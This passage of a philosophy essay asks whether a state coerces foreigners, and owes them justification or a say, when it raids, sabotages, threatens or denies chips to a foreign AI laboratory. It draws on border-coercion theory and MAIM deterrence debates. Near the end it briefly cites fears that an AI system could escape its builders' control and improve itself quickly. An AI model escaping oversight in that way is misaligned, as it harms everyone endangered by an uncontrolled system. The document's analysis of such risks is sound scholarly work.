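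Wellman appeals to freedom of association. Abizadeh replies that this freedom protects people from being forced to associate, but doesn't show that they may use force to keep others away. Four friends playing chess in a park may refuse to play with a stranger, but that doesn't entitle them to drag him off the next bench. Wellman also asks whether a state's claim to limit entry differs from an owner's claim to her land. Abizadeh answers, as he did about Miller's neighbour, that property laws need a democratic justification too.

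The reply about association shows that Wellman needs a further argument for using force, but not that the stranger must get a vote. Suppose the park has a warden who hears both sides. If the stranger had been knocking over the pieces, the warden could send him away without asking him to help write the park's rules.

### Short and long subjection

James thinks coercion calls for democratic participation only if it is both involuntary and indefinite. He suggests different justifications for different foreigners. Visitors from rich democracies choose to come under another country's laws for a short time, so their consent is enough. Refugees have no real choice, so a state owes them strong reasons that treat them as free and equal, but not a vote while their subjection is temporary. Immigrants who settle, and refugees who stay for a long time, should be able to take part in politics, because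 they put down roots and can't easily leave.

James argues that duration matters because people vote repeatedly, which makes voting a suitable way to justify power they live under year after year. On his view, the port needs strong reasons for locking up the sailor, who had no choice, but it doesn't need to give him a vote, because he will be out in two weeks.

However, James goes directly from good reasons to participation, which leaves out the people who most need something in between. Cuba and the United States exercised power over the refugees aboard the *St. Louis* only briefly, and James would say that both countries owed them very strong reasons. But the governments that turned the refugees away also judged whether their own reasons were strong enough. An independent judge with the power to let the passengers land would have helped them far more than a vote at a later election.

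James also says that border coercion normally lasts only a short time, which is true of an hour at passport control. But a poor woman in Zambia whose husband lives in Texas might apply for a visa every year for twelve years, and American officials might refuse her each time. James holds that a state owes a democratic justification to anyone it coerces indefinitely without her free choice. He infers that only long-term residents qualify, but this woman seems to meet both conditions. He could treat the refusals as twelve separate short episodes, though this is hard to believe when the same rule produced all of them.

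The length of the coercion may be only a rough guide to how much it disrupts a person's life. Miglino (2021) writes that coercion entitles a person to inclusion only if it interferes with her ability to choose and pursue a plan for her life. The sailor loses two weeks and goes back to sea, while the woman in Zambia may lose her marriage. On this view, a single act of coercion can be enough if it changes the rest of someone's life. Miglino calls the condition essentially uncontested, but Abizadeh doesn't seem to accept it, since he would use coercion's effect on a person's plans only to decide how large a say she gets.

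#### Buchanan on legitimacy and authority

James takes a deeper reason for doubting Abizadeh from the philosopher Allen Buchanan, who distinguishes political legitimacy from political authority. A government has legitimacy if it is morally justified in making and enforcing laws. It has authority if the people under it also have a moral obligation to obey it. Buchanan thinks a government can gain legitimacy by protecting human rights and treating those under its power with equal concern and respect. He denies that people have a right not to be coerced into doing what justice already requires.

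Buchanan brings in democracy later, to explain how some people can rule others who are their equals. If each citizen has an equal say in choosing who governs, the citizens owe it to one another to obey the law.

Under Buchanan's distinction, the port may be justified in locking the sailor in his room even if he has no duty to obey the port. He has a duty not to give people cholera, which is a good reason to stay in the room, but he would have that duty anywhere, even if the port had no quarantine law. Abizadeh tends to treat permission to use force and a right to obedience as one thing. Buchanan separates them, and only the right to obedience seems to depend on a vote.

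James infers that there is no need to create a global demos until a global state exists, and that once one exists, moving between countries would no longer be immigration. Yet he also quotes Buchanan's conclusion that political legitimacy requires democracy wherever the institutions for it are available. Abizadeh asks democrats to build institutions that foreigners can take part in, and if some become available, Buchanan's principle might require states to use them. The disagreement is then about whether anyone has a duty to build them.

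### Undemocratic but not wrong

The philosopher Uwe Steinhoff makes a more sweeping objection. He argues that democratic legitimacy, as Abizadeh uses the phrase, is morally irrelevant. In his view, showing that a border regime is democratically illegitimate gives no reason to think it is impermissible or violates anyone's rights. He concludes that there is no valid democratic argument against border coercion.

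In his later paper on border coercion, Abizadeh concedes that coercive power may sometimes be legitimate without being democratically legitimate. But he thinks a state that uses such power acquires "dynamic duties" to make democratic legitimation possible in the future.

A colonial governor might tax the islanders fairly, spend the money on a hospital they badly need, and set up honest courts. It may well be permissible for him to keep collecting the tax. If Steinhoff is right, though, the islanders' lack of a vote doesn't even count against the arrangement. Most democrats would say that it does, and that the governor should prepare for elections while he runs the hospital. Steinhoff could reply that the islanders have a moral right to govern themselves, which explains the governor's duty without any mention of legitimacy. That would be a fair correction to Abizadeh's vocabulary, but it would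 leave open whether foreigners at a border have a similar right.

Illegitimacy may also change what a coerced person has to do. Scherz and Sandven (2022), in *Rescue missions in the Mediterranean*, discuss European states that prosecute people for rescuing migrants at sea. They argue that people have a weighty reason to comply with even an unjust decision if its source is legitimate. If the source is illegitimate, that reason disappears, and people may be justified in resisting. Their argument shows how calling a border regime illegitimate could have practical consequences. It doesn't establish Abizadeh's standard, because they treat legitimacy as justified authority, which needn't depend on votes.

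These consequences may be unwelcome to Abizadeh. James, following Miller, says that Abizadeh's argument allows anyone to disregard any coercive border law, even a rich person ignoring the laws of a very poor country. Abizadeh could answer that people often have other reasons to comply, as the sailor does in the cholera example. A French house-hunter, for example, might have a duty not to push up rents in a crowded town, whether or not he had a vote there.

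Steinhoff's objection succeeds against the view that a state must stop coercing foreigners until they have a vote. It is much weaker against the claim that the state should work towards giving them one. It doesn't affect the sailor's claims to an explanation, a hearing and his lost wages, because these can rest on his rights, without any theory of democratic legitimacy.

### In whose name

The objections so far have assumed that a state coerces citizens and foreigners to different degrees. In 2005, the philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that their relation to the state also differs in kind. Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2018), a set of course notes, quotes him on the "dual role" that members of a society play. They are subject to its authority, and it exercises that authority in their name. A citizen who pays a tax she hates pays it to a government that claims to act for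 her and expects her to uphold its laws. Nagel thinks the state therefore owes her a justification for the economic inequalities that those laws produce.

Nagel thinks a state doesn't have to justify its immigration laws to foreigners, because the laws are "not imposed in their name" (quoted in Abizadeh 2007, *Cooperation, Pervasive Impact, and Coercion*) and the state doesn't ask foreigners to accept and uphold them. He is writing about distributive justice, meaning how a society should share out wealth and opportunities, not about voting. But someone could extend his idea and say that a state owes a vote only to the people it claims to act for. That would explain why the sailor has no vote without denying that the port coerces him.

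A. J. Julius objected that a state could then escape its duties by claiming no authority over the people it coerces. Harry (2005), in the Crooked Timber blog post *Nagel's Atlas*, praised Julius for starting from Nagel's own assumptions and showing that the boundaries of justice are still global. Abizadeh makes much the same objection and calls Nagel's principle perverse, because the closer a tyrant's rule came to slavery, the less anyone could criticise it as unjust. Under the principle, a tyrant would owe his people justice if he pretended to rule on their behalf, but not if he admitted that he was merely using them.

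Nagel argued that colonial rule counts as being in the name of the colonised, because colonial governments expected people to uphold the laws and claimed to serve their interests. Defenders of Nagel have extended this answer to tyrants, since rulers nearly always claim that their subjects have a duty to obey. Abizadeh replies that some cases of pure coercion must fall outside Nagel's condition, however generously one reads it. Otherwise the condition would add nothing to the requirement that the state coerce people.

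The defenders' answer works fairly well for tyrants at home, because a ruler who wants millions of people to pay taxes and turn up for work can hardly avoid asking for their obedience. It works badly for force used abroad, because a state can sink a boat or flatten a building without asking anyone there to obey. Beckman (2025), in *Legitimacy at sea. Authority and extraterritorial border controls*, reaches a similar point from his own theory. He argues that legitimacy requires de facto authority (authority that a state has in fact), and that states may lack it over migrants they intercept in international waters. If so, the migrants can call the interception unjust, but not illegitimate in his sense.

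Nagel's argument also requires immigration law to be pure coercion, and it may not be. Miller later argued that states expect foreigners to comply with it as a matter of duty. A state that demands this can't also say it owes foreigners no justification because it never asked them to accept anything.

Nagel's argument applies only to what members of a society owe one another as members. He believes that everyone has basic human rights against everyone else, whether or not they share a state. So even if he is right that outsiders have no claim to an equal share of a country's wealth or to a vote in its elections, the sailor can still object to being locked up for no good reason. For that right to be worth anything, the sailor also needs someone to complain to.

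### Different kinds of coercion

Michael Blake, from whom Abizadeh took the autonomy principle, offers a less drastic way to distinguish foreigners from citizens. According to Abizadeh, Blake first argued that a state can simply tell outsiders that it doesn't coerce them. Border controls make that hard to maintain, but Blake anticipated this objection and replied that each form of coercion "requires a distinct form of justification". A state coerces its citizens through the laws of property, contract and tax, which determine what each of them owns, so it has to justify the resulting inequalities to them. Turning someone away at the border is also coercive, but Blake thinks it calls for a different justification.

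Abizadeh asks what makes the two forms so different, and considers several answers:

- Perhaps only coercion at home has a profound effect on people's lives. But migrants sell everything they have and risk drowning because closed borders affect their lives so profoundly.
- Perhaps only coercion at home operates through a system of law. But then a state could reduce what it owes foreigners by coercing them lawlessly, which is as perverse as Nagel's principle.
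- Perhaps only coercion at home regulates how people produce and exchange things. But border controls do this too, as any migrant worker knows, because they determine who may work where.

These replies are effective against the claim that border coercion never creates the same duties as coercion at home, but they don't refute Blake's general idea, which seems plainly right. A taxpayer can ask why she pays more than her neighbour, but it would be odd for the sailor to ask for a share of the port's tax revenue. He wants to know when he can leave and who will pay his wages. Abizadeh already allows the size of a person's say to vary with what she has at stake. If Blake is right, what a state owes her may also vary in kind, with access to a judge owed in some cases and a vote in others.

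The woman in Zambia has a strong claim to some share in making the rule that has kept her from her husband for twelve years, because appealing a single refusal won't help if the official applied the rule correctly. The sailor, by contrast, needs a judge this week. If a state kills someone, neither a judge nor a vote can help the victim afterwards, although a court can still compensate the family. The state therefore has to provide whatever it owes the victim personally, beyond good reasons, before it acts.

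## Whom would a government coerce by disabling a foreign AI project?

Before State A can give people in State B whatever it owes them, it has to know who they are, and that depends on how it stops the project. A bomb, a corrupted file and an unfilled order for chips may each delay the laboratory by a year, but they affect the people who work there differently and harm different people outside it.

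### Proposals for stopping a rival's AI

In March 2025, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argued that rival powers would sabotage any state that tried to build superintelligence alone. Superintelligence here means AI that exceeds human abilities in every strategically important field. They called the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers don't attack each other because each could destroy the other.

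Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the argument into three claims, with the United States in the lead and China as its rival. The first is that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. The second is that China therefore attacks American AI projects, and the third is that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. Delaney gives the first claim a probability of about 70 per cent and each of the others about 60 per cent, assuming the claims before it are true. Multiplying 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 gives a chance of about 25 per cent that such attacks or threats slow AI down by at least six months. The possible attacks he lists escalate from cyberattacks and anonymous sabotage to killing researchers, missile strikes and finally nuclear weapons.

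Delaney separates this prediction from a recommendation that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also make. They think states should keep the threat of sabotage in place, because it would push both sides to develop AI slowly and together.

Delaney's attacker is China, which has no competitive national elections, though he says the roles could be reversed. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) reverses them. Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, wrote the report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He assumes that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at a wide variety of tasks) is imminent or already exists, and asks what this would mean for American rivalry with China. His nine recommendations include that officials rehearse a scenario to find out when and how the United States might intervene against a Chinese project, and that they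 open diplomatic channels with China about AI.

Press coverage focused on bombing. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, reports that Stokes wants preparations to extend to strikes on Chinese data centres, and quotes him on sabotage by infiltration or cyberattack. The difference in emphasis matters for the question of coercion because officials who work out when they would attack haven't yet authorised anyone to do it. Once they sign an order, they may have begun to coerce people who will never hear about it.

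### What attacks on data centres do to bystanders

Iran and Ukraine both attacked data centres in 2026. These were wartime attacks, not attempts to stop a dangerous AI system, but they give some idea of how State A's raid might affect people unconnected with the laboratory.

In March, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, the strikes cut power, and the fire suppression systems then caused water damage. Six months later, Amazon concluded it couldn't restore data that customers had kept only at two of the sites. Most customers had been able to resume work elsewhere, from backups or by copying data they could still reach.

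In October, Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centres belonging to Yandex, a Russian internet company whose services include search and maps. Ukraine was retaliating for Russian strikes on its own data centres. People across Russia had trouble sending emails, making payments and finding their way around. Two of the Yandex sites ran both AI and everyday cloud services, so an attacker who cared only about the AI would still have disrupted the cloud services.

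State A may face the same problem if the laboratory shares a building with a bank. Delaney suggests that people who favour deterrence by sabotage should want data centres in remote places, away from critical civilian infrastructure, so that an attack kills fewer people. But State B decides where to build, and it may prefer a site that State A would hesitate to bomb.

The Yandex strikes also show how two ways of stopping a project can reinforce each other, since a raid delays a laboratory much longer if nobody will sell it new machines. The company's supercomputers ran on American-designed chips, which the Council on Foreign Relations expects Russia to have difficulty replacing.

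### Five ways of stopping the project

Neither Abizadeh nor Miller wrote about AI or air strikes, so the table extends their views in ways they might dispute. On Abizadeh's test, State A subjects people to coercion if it uses, authorises or threatens physical force against them. On Miller's, State A coerces people only if it pushes them into a fairly specific course of action or leaves them without enough worthwhile options, and anything less is prevention. Under the legal version of the all-subjected principle, all that matters is whether State A claims to bind them by law.

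| What State A does | Abizadeh's test | Miller's test | Legal version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks a site with staff inside | Coercion | Coercion of anyone it kills, injures or traps; unclear for the rest | Binds nobody in State B |
| Secretly sabotages machines and hurts nobody | Open | Prevention | Binds nobody in State B |
| Secretly authorises force against the staff | Coercion, if its forces are able to act | Prevention at most | Binds nobody in State B |
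| Publicly threatens to attack | Coercion, if it threatens force against people | Prevention if it forbids the project; coercion if it demands a specific act | Binds nobody, unless State A also makes a law |
| Refuses to supply chips | Not coercion of the laboratory | Prevention at most | Binds sellers, but not the laboratory |

#### An attack on a staffed site

Miller's test is hard to apply to a raid. Abizadeh observes that Miller discusses coercion only in the form of threats, and State A may bomb the site without threatening anyone first. But Miller agrees that a state coerces people when it handcuffs them, and that closing off someone's options becomes coercive when too few remain. By that standard, State A coerces an engineer who is trapped under a collapsed ceiling, because she has no options left. Her colleague who was at home during the raid can look for another job, so Miller could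 say that State A has prevented him from doing one kind of work without coercing him.

Suppose State A telephones an hour beforehand and tells everyone to get out. It is then forcing the staff to do something specific, to leave the building, on pain of death, which is coercion by Miller's own definition. The warning makes State A's act clearly coercive but probably saves the staff's lives, so the more coercive of two acts need not be the worse one.

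#### Sabotage that hurts nobody

Suppose instead that State A's agents repeatedly corrupt the laboratory's training run, the long computation in which an AI system learns, and the engineers blame faulty equipment. Abizadeh's definitions don't settle whether this is coercion. In 2008, Abizadeh described physical force as acting on a person's "body and physical environment", which might include the machines she works with. In 2010, Abizadeh narrowed the definition to acting on her body or restricting the space in which it can move.

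Under the later definition, a cyberattack counts as force if it jams the data centre's doors with people inside, but not if it ruins a year's work and leaves the doors unlocked. However, he treats force as sufficient for coercion, not necessary. He acknowledges in a note that "other preemptive techniques" may also be coercive, but doesn't say which.

People ordinarily say that a vandal who slashes a car's tyres has damaged the owner's property, not that he has coerced her, even if she can't get to work. Abizadeh objects to force because it uses a person's body for purposes that aren't hers, and ruining a file doesn't do that either. But a vandal doesn't usually care where the owner was going, whereas State A breaks the machines to stop the engineers from finishing their project, and it will break them again if they carry on. In that respect, it is more like a man who slashes his wife's tyres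 every morning so that she can't leave him.

Secret sabotage also deceives the project's engineers. Engineers who spend months looking for a fault that State A keeps reintroducing are following its plan without knowing it, and Joseph Raz's third condition of autonomy excludes such manipulation as well as coercion. Abizadeh's democratic principle covers only coercion, so he would have to extend it to protect them. But he cares about coercion because it subjects one person to another's will, and it is hard to see why it should matter that State A did this by deceiving the engineers rather than coercing them.

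Miller can answer more simply that the engineers can do other work. State A has only prevented them from building one machine, and that doesn't by itself entitle them to a share in the decision.

#### A secret order

State A's government might sign a secret order that allows its special forces to seize State B's engineers if the project reaches a certain stage. Abizadeh would count the engineers as subject to coercion from the day it was signed, provided the forces can reach them, just as he counts the Zambian engineer whose name is on a secret list at the American border. State B's engineers have a stronger complaint than she does, because the order applies to them even if they never travel.

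If the order allows State A's agents to destroy machines but not to touch people, it is as hard to classify as the sabotage itself. But governments can't always limit an order to machines. An order that allows agents to enter a guarded building at night will probably have to say what they may do to the guards.

In his 2010 reply, Abizadeh also sets out a rule-of-law principle, which he doesn't include among the claims that Miller rejects. It holds that a state's use of force against people is legitimate only if it follows public, general and standing laws, impartially applied. A secret order against one laboratory is neither public nor general, so it would fail this principle even if Miller were right that it coerces nobody.

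State A could reply that the principle is meant for police and courts, since no army publishes its targets in advance. That is reasonable in a war, but the two states may be at peace, and the engineers may be civilians who have broken no law of their own country. To deny them the principle's protection, State A has to treat them as enemy soldiers, and the order alone doesn't give them that status.

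#### A public threat

A threat may be too vague to fit Abizadeh's conditions neatly. He requires the person making it to state both what he will do and what act by the other person would lead him to do it. Critics of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction object that there is no definite point at which an AI project becomes dangerous enough to attack, so nobody can say exactly what the engineers must not do. Delaney replies that vague threats can still deter. NATO countries haven't said exactly what would make them shoot down a Russian aircraft, and he thinks Russia is more cautious as a result.

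A vague threat of force probably does meet Abizadeh's condition, so long as the engineers know roughly what might provoke an attack. It may restrict them more than a precise threat would, because they have to be more cautious when they don't know exactly what would provoke one. But if State B's engineers slow down only because they have guessed what State A would do, State A has communicated no threat. Abizadeh could then count them as subject to coercion only if State A had authorised force against them.

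Who receives State A's threat also matters. Suppose State A tells State B's government to close the laboratory within a month or see it bombed. On Miller's test, this looks like coercion of the government, since it demands a fairly specific act. The engineers are more like a hostage whose kidnapper sends the ransom note to her parents. The note threatens the parents and tells them what they must do, but the kidnapper will hurt the hostage. Abizadeh's conditions for a threat don't quite fit her, because whether she is hurt doesn't depend on what she does. She is still subject to coercion, because her kidnapper is ready to use force on her.

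If Jane coerces Peter by threatening to kill him for going to the Thai restaurant, then State A coerces the engineers by threatening to kill them for going to work. Miller can classify State A's direct order to the engineers not to build the machine as prevention because it rules out only one thing, but Jane's threat also rules out only one thing.

Threats can also last much longer than raids. James thinks that a state owes democratic legitimation only to people it coerces involuntarily and indefinitely, which seems to exclude the victims of a single night's bombing. But the deterrence that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang favour is supposed to hold while states develop superintelligence slowly, and Delaney considers whether it could last for years or decades. An engineer who spent her whole career under such a threat would have a good claim to meet both of James's conditions, and her claim to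 a say in the deterrence would strengthen as it became more effective.

#### Refusing to supply chips

A baker who refuses to sell someone bread doesn't coerce him, however hungry he is, but it is quite different if she stands outside the other bakeries with a shotgun. State A has a similar range of options. Its own factories can refuse to sell chips to the laboratory, it can forbid other companies at home to sell them, or it can stop companies in other countries from selling them by threatening their managers or boarding their ships.

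If State A's factories decline to sell chips to the laboratory, State A neither uses nor threatens force against the laboratory's staff. It withholds only what was its own to give. The laboratory may be worse off than it would be after a successful sabotage operation, but its engineers remain free to find another supplier or make their own chips. If State A forbids its own companies to sell, it coerces their managers, who can at least vote in its elections.

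Boarding a foreign ship coerces its crew. It is less clear whether this also coerces the engineers waiting for the cargo, because Abizadeh's test concerns force against *them*. Yet if a gangster turned away a restaurant's suppliers at gunpoint until the owner shut it down, most people would say that he was coercing her as well as the suppliers. He uses force to take away an option that someone else was willing to give her, so that she will close. State A would be doing the same to the laboratory, so this is probably one of the further techniques that Abizadeh allows for.

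A laboratory can rent computing power in another country without importing chips, so State A might require a licence for any advanced chips used in foreign data centres that serve the laboratory. This rule would fall somewhere between declining to sell chips and stopping others from selling them.

Suppose State A does this, and the owner of a data centre in a third country wants to rent its machines to the laboratory in State B. If the only penalty is that State A will stop selling him chips, his position is much like that of the woman whose brother will stop lending her his car if she smokes in it, which isn't coercion on Abizadeh's account. If State A claims that its law binds him and can fine or imprison him for renting out chips he already has, it subjects him to coercion, and on the legal version he should have a say too.

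The engineers in State B have no claim on either ground, although State A made the rule because of them. State A neither orders nor threatens them. A rule that State A aims at one country can therefore coerce people in another, while affecting but not coercing the people it is meant to stop.

### Four groups of foreigners

An act that coerces one person can affect another without coercing them. The table below applies Abizadeh's test to four groups of people. As before, his definitions don't settle some of the cases.

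| Group | Raid on a staffed site | Secret sabotage | Public threat of raids | Refusal of chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The project's staff and owners | Staff coerced; absent owners open | Open | Staff coerced; absent owners open | Affected |
| People who depend on the same facilities | Affected | Affected | Affected | Affected |
| State B's other residents | Affected, except near the site | Affected | Affected, except near the site | Affected |
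| People in third countries | Affected | Affected | Affected | Affected, except sellers whom State A threatens |

#### Staff and owners

The staff of a data centre include guards, electricians and cleaners as well as engineers. State A may regard the engineers as partly responsible for the danger, but it can hardly think this of the cleaners. Abizadeh's test doesn't distinguish between them, because it concerns whom State A uses force against, and bombing the data centre would use force against all of them.

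State A hasn't used force against a shareholder who lives abroad, even though she may lose more money in the raid than the cleaner earns in a lifetime. It has damaged her property, so this case is like the sabotaged machines.

It is less clear whether the government would coerce the laboratory's founder. Suppose he has worked towards this one machine for twenty years and now runs the project from another country, out of range. Abizadeh would call a threat to end a pianist's career coercive even without physical force, because of what it would do to the pianist's plans for life. A threat to destroy the machine might coerce the founder for the same reason.

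The danger an AI project poses affects whether State A may threaten him, not whether it is coercing him. Some readers will resist the comparison with playing the piano because that doesn't endanger anyone, but the police coerce even a bank robber when they surround the building, and few people think they are wrong to do so.

#### People who depend on the same facilities

Most of the people inconvenienced by the drone attacks in the Gulf and Russia were probably nowhere near the drones. They were customers who couldn't pay for things or reach their data. On Abizadeh's test, the attacks seem to have affected these customers without coercing them, because the attacker used no force on them and didn't have to want anything from them.

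The same is true of a patient whose hospital, in a third country, keeps its records on the laboratory's machines. If State A destroys the records and her doctor gives her a drug to which she is allergic, she may die. The raid would still not coerce her, just as a company doesn't coerce people it poisons by accident. She or her family may have a far more serious complaint than the engineer who loses only her job, but it would be a complaint about being harmed rather than coerced, and it would support a claim to compensation more directly than a claim to a vote.

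Her position changes if State A intends the disruption. State A might attack the shared machines so that ordinary people lose their payments and medical records and press State B's government to close the laboratory. It then does to these people what a besieging army does to a town, making life hard for them until someone else gives in. If it announces this plan in advance, it may be making a coercive threat, at least against anyone the disruption would leave without an adequate range of options. Two identical power cuts can therefore coerce different people, depending on whether State A intended to disrupt ordinary people's lives.

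#### State B's other residents

The families next to the data centre are the most difficult people to classify. State A intends to destroy the machines, and it may know that the blast will also bring down the families' flats without wanting it to. Abizadeh says that a coercive act must be intentional, and one could argue that State A doesn't intentionally do anything to the families. His reason for objecting to force also fits them badly, because their deaths are of no use to State A and so it isn't using their bodies for its own purposes.

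Still, it would be perverse if State A owed a say to the engineers it targets and nothing comparable to the children it knows it will kill. Suppose two policemen are chasing a thief through a crowd. One trips and falls on a woman, while the other sees her in his way and shoves her aside. Neither has anything against her, but the second deliberately uses force on her as a step towards catching someone else. State A's officials resemble him if they estimate how many people will die in the flats and approve the raid anyway, because they have authorised force that they know will fall on particular people. This is enough to count the families as subject to coercion, though Abizadeh doesn't discuss such a case.

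The comparison isn't perfect, because the policeman needs the woman out of his way, whereas State A would prefer the flats to be empty. Someone who thinks this difference matters will say the families are victims of the raid but are not coerced. Even then, it would be strange to consult the engineers before the raid but not the families.

People on the other side of the country would mostly just hear about a raid on the news. They may lose any benefits the AI would have brought them, pay taxes to rebuild the site and fear that a war will follow. These effects are serious, but State A hasn't used force against these people or threatened to.

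More extreme attacks would reach them directly. The most severe on Delaney's list are high-altitude nuclear explosions, which would wreck electronics across the continental United States. Such an explosion might not touch anyone's body at first, so Abizadeh's definition of force wouldn't obviously cover it. Miller's test would cover it more clearly, because people without electricity, running water or working hospitals have very few worthwhile options left, and Miller accepts that closing that many options counts as coercion.

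#### People in third countries

Some people in third countries lose from State A's action because they sell to the laboratory, own shares in it or store their data alongside the laboratory's. State A coerces them only if it also uses or threatens force against them, as it might against the crew of a ship carrying chips.

But the data centre may be in a third country. The sites that Iran attacked in the Gulf, for example, belonged to an American company. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may increasingly become targets for adversaries who want to harm their rivals. If State B's laboratory trains its system in State C and State A bombs the building, the attack endangers the guards and neighbours in State C. The engineers, who are in State B, are much closer to victims of sabotage. Most of the people whom State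 A coerces are then citizens of a country with which it has no dispute.

Many more people in third countries may gain. If State A is right about the machine, its attack saves their lives, and saving people from a danger does not in itself coerce them. The all-affected principle would give these people a say both in whether State A attacks and in whether the laboratory builds the machine, because the engineers are putting their lives at risk without asking them. Abizadeh's principle gives them no say in either decision, since neither State A nor, so far, the laboratory is using force on them.

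## Does self-defence remove the duty to justify the act to foreigners?

Nobody has to consult a man who is running at a crowd with a knife before tripping him. If State A is right about the laboratory, it can say much the same about the engineers. They started building a machine that might kill billions of people without asking any of those people whether they would accept the risk, so it seems strange to insist that State A hear the engineers before it raids the data centre.

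This objection is harder for Abizadeh to answer than any of Miller's, because it doesn't depend on what coercion means. One could accept that a raid coerces the engineers and still think that people who endanger others lose any claim to a say in how they are stopped.

### Stopping a murderer

Abizadeh makes no exception for defensive force. When he first explained coercive acts in 2008, one of his examples was an official who holds someone back from committing a murder. In his reply to Miller, he cites section 25 of Canada's Criminal Code, which lets officers use force that is likely to kill when necessary to stop someone from killing or gravely injuring others. He thinks everyone subject to this law, including would-be murderers, has a right to take part in making it, as with the law against murder.

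A would-be murderer might make two different complaints, even though giving murderers a say in the law on stopping murderers sounds absurd. The first is that somebody stopped him. The philosopher Daniel Haeuser observes that people forced not to murder or steal don't seem to have a valid complaint, whereas people forced to keep their promises or be faithful to their spouses do. The second is about who decided that he was a murderer, and on what evidence. An innocent man whom the police have mistaken for a murderer would rightly make this complaint too.

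In Canada, the law sets out when officers may shoot, citizens can vote for the parliament that makes it, and a court can later review whether an officer had reasonable grounds. Shooting someone during a knife attack doesn't require a vote at that moment because people had a chance to take part earlier, as Miller's neighbour did before he came to the door.

Abizadeh's later paper, which introduces dynamic duties, also lists self-defence in its subtitle. He could reply that State A needs no further permission from the engineers if they could help to make a law that authorises the raid. He could add that if there is no such law, the raid may still be legitimate, but State A has a dynamic duty to work towards arrangements in which people like the engineers have a part.

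### "Unilateral and coercive"

In March 2025, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) of the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, criticised the proposal that states should deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening sabotage. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, they called such threats "unilateral and coercive", according to a reply by Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja (2025), *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this mistakes self-defence for aggression. They think the coercive act is trying to gain total dominance through superintelligence, and that a rival who threatens to sabotage the attempt is only trying to keep some balance of power. They also say that pursuing such dominance can be considered an act of war.

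On Abizadeh's account, an act can be coercive without being wrong, as when the police rightly hold back a murderer. Both sides, however, treat "coercive" as an accusation. If Abizadeh is right, the RAND researchers could be correct that threats of sabotage are coercive, at least when they are threats of force against people, and Hendrycks and Khoja could still be correct that the rival is in the wrong.

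Trying to build superintelligence is less clearly coercive. If State B's government plans to use superintelligence to disarm State A and then dictate terms, it is preparing to coerce people, and it may already have authorised force against them. But Hendrycks and Khoja's argument doesn't depend on such a plan. They say states can't trust a rival's assurances, and that Russia, for example, wouldn't be comforted by an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully. This explains why State A would be afraid, but it doesn't show that State B is coercing anyone, since a country doesn't coerce all its neighbours just by having a much larger army.

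Hendrycks and Khoja also fear that an AI system might escape the control of the state that built it, which would endanger that state's allies as well as its rivals. In that case, nobody would be using the system to impose their will on anyone. The laboratory is more like a man who makes fireworks in the cellar of a block of flats. He isn't coercing the people upstairs, but he is risking their lives for his own profit without asking them, so they have an excellent reason to want somebody to stop him.

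State A has a stronger case if it makes this complaint than if it accuses the laboratory of coercion. But the complaint also applies to State A, because a raid that might start a war endangers people in third countries, who haven't agreed to that risk either. And if State A's own laboratory is building a similar machine, State A is imposing the same kind of risk as the laboratory it raids. It would then be hard to tell whether the raid was meant to prevent a disaster or to win the race.

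### The usual conditions for defensive force

Philosophers and lawyers generally hold that force used in self-defence or to defend others should meet four conditions. The person it is used on should be liable to it. It should be necessary, meaning that nothing less harmful would work. The harm it does should be in proportion to the harm it prevents. And the attack should be imminent. Force against the man with the knife clearly meets all four conditions, but it is less clear that force against a machine that might be dangerous in two years' time does.

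#### Liability

A person is liable to defensive force if something she has done means that using it on her doesn't wrong her. The philosopher Jeff McMahan bases liability on moral responsibility for an unjust threat. He thinks even a careful driver is liable if her well-maintained car suddenly swerves towards a pedestrian, because she knew that driving always carries a small risk. On a view like this, the laboratory's leaders may well be liable, because they know that their machine could be dangerous, could stop building it, and expect to become rich or powerful if it works.

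However, they are liable only to the force that State A needs to use. If it can stop the project by destroying the machines while the building is empty, they may be liable to lose their machines but not their lives. Timing is also a difficulty. Suppose the laboratory is training the system this year and will decide next year whether to switch it on. State A would be using force on the leaders partly because of a decision they haven't made, and they might still decide not to switch it on.

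Some engineers have read the same warnings as the leaders, while others maintain the cooling pumps or have heard only that the tests are going well. The night cleaner, the families next door and the patients whose hospital keeps its records on the same machines have done nothing to create the danger. State A can't show that the cleaner is liable by pointing out that she works for people who are.

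State A might still be justified in risking the cleaner's life if so many other lives depended on it, but the justification would then be that her death was the lesser evil. She would be losing her life for other people's sake without having forfeited anything. A government that does this owes her family an explanation and compensation, and it can't refuse them on the ground that it was defending itself. So even if self-defence fully justifies the act to the laboratory's founder, it doesn't justify it to the cleaner.

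#### Necessity

Hendrycks and Khoja recommend "escalation ladders", in which a state starts with mild interference and takes more drastic action only if the rival carries on. This fits the requirement of necessity because it gives State A a chance to find out whether something less than a raid would be enough.

Other writers doubt that states need to attack each other's projects. Mazarr, one of the three RAND researchers, suggests in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the United States and China formally promise not to. Each would instead watch the other's progress closely, avoid falling far behind, and make its own society harder to harm, for example by dispersing its data centres and protecting its power grid. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want the United States to become more resilient in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*,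 and they don't try to restrict the pace of AI progress.

Their advice is more convincing about a hostile rival than about an AI system that nobody controls. A state can spread out its data centres so that an enemy can't destroy them all, but it isn't obvious what would protect people from a system much cleverer than they are. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly, in many small steps over a long period, so that societies will meet its dangers one at a time and can prepare for them. If he is right, State A has alternatives to a raid. But Hendrycks and Khoja think that AI systems could improve themselves very quickly once they were doing all the research, in which case there might be no time to build defences.

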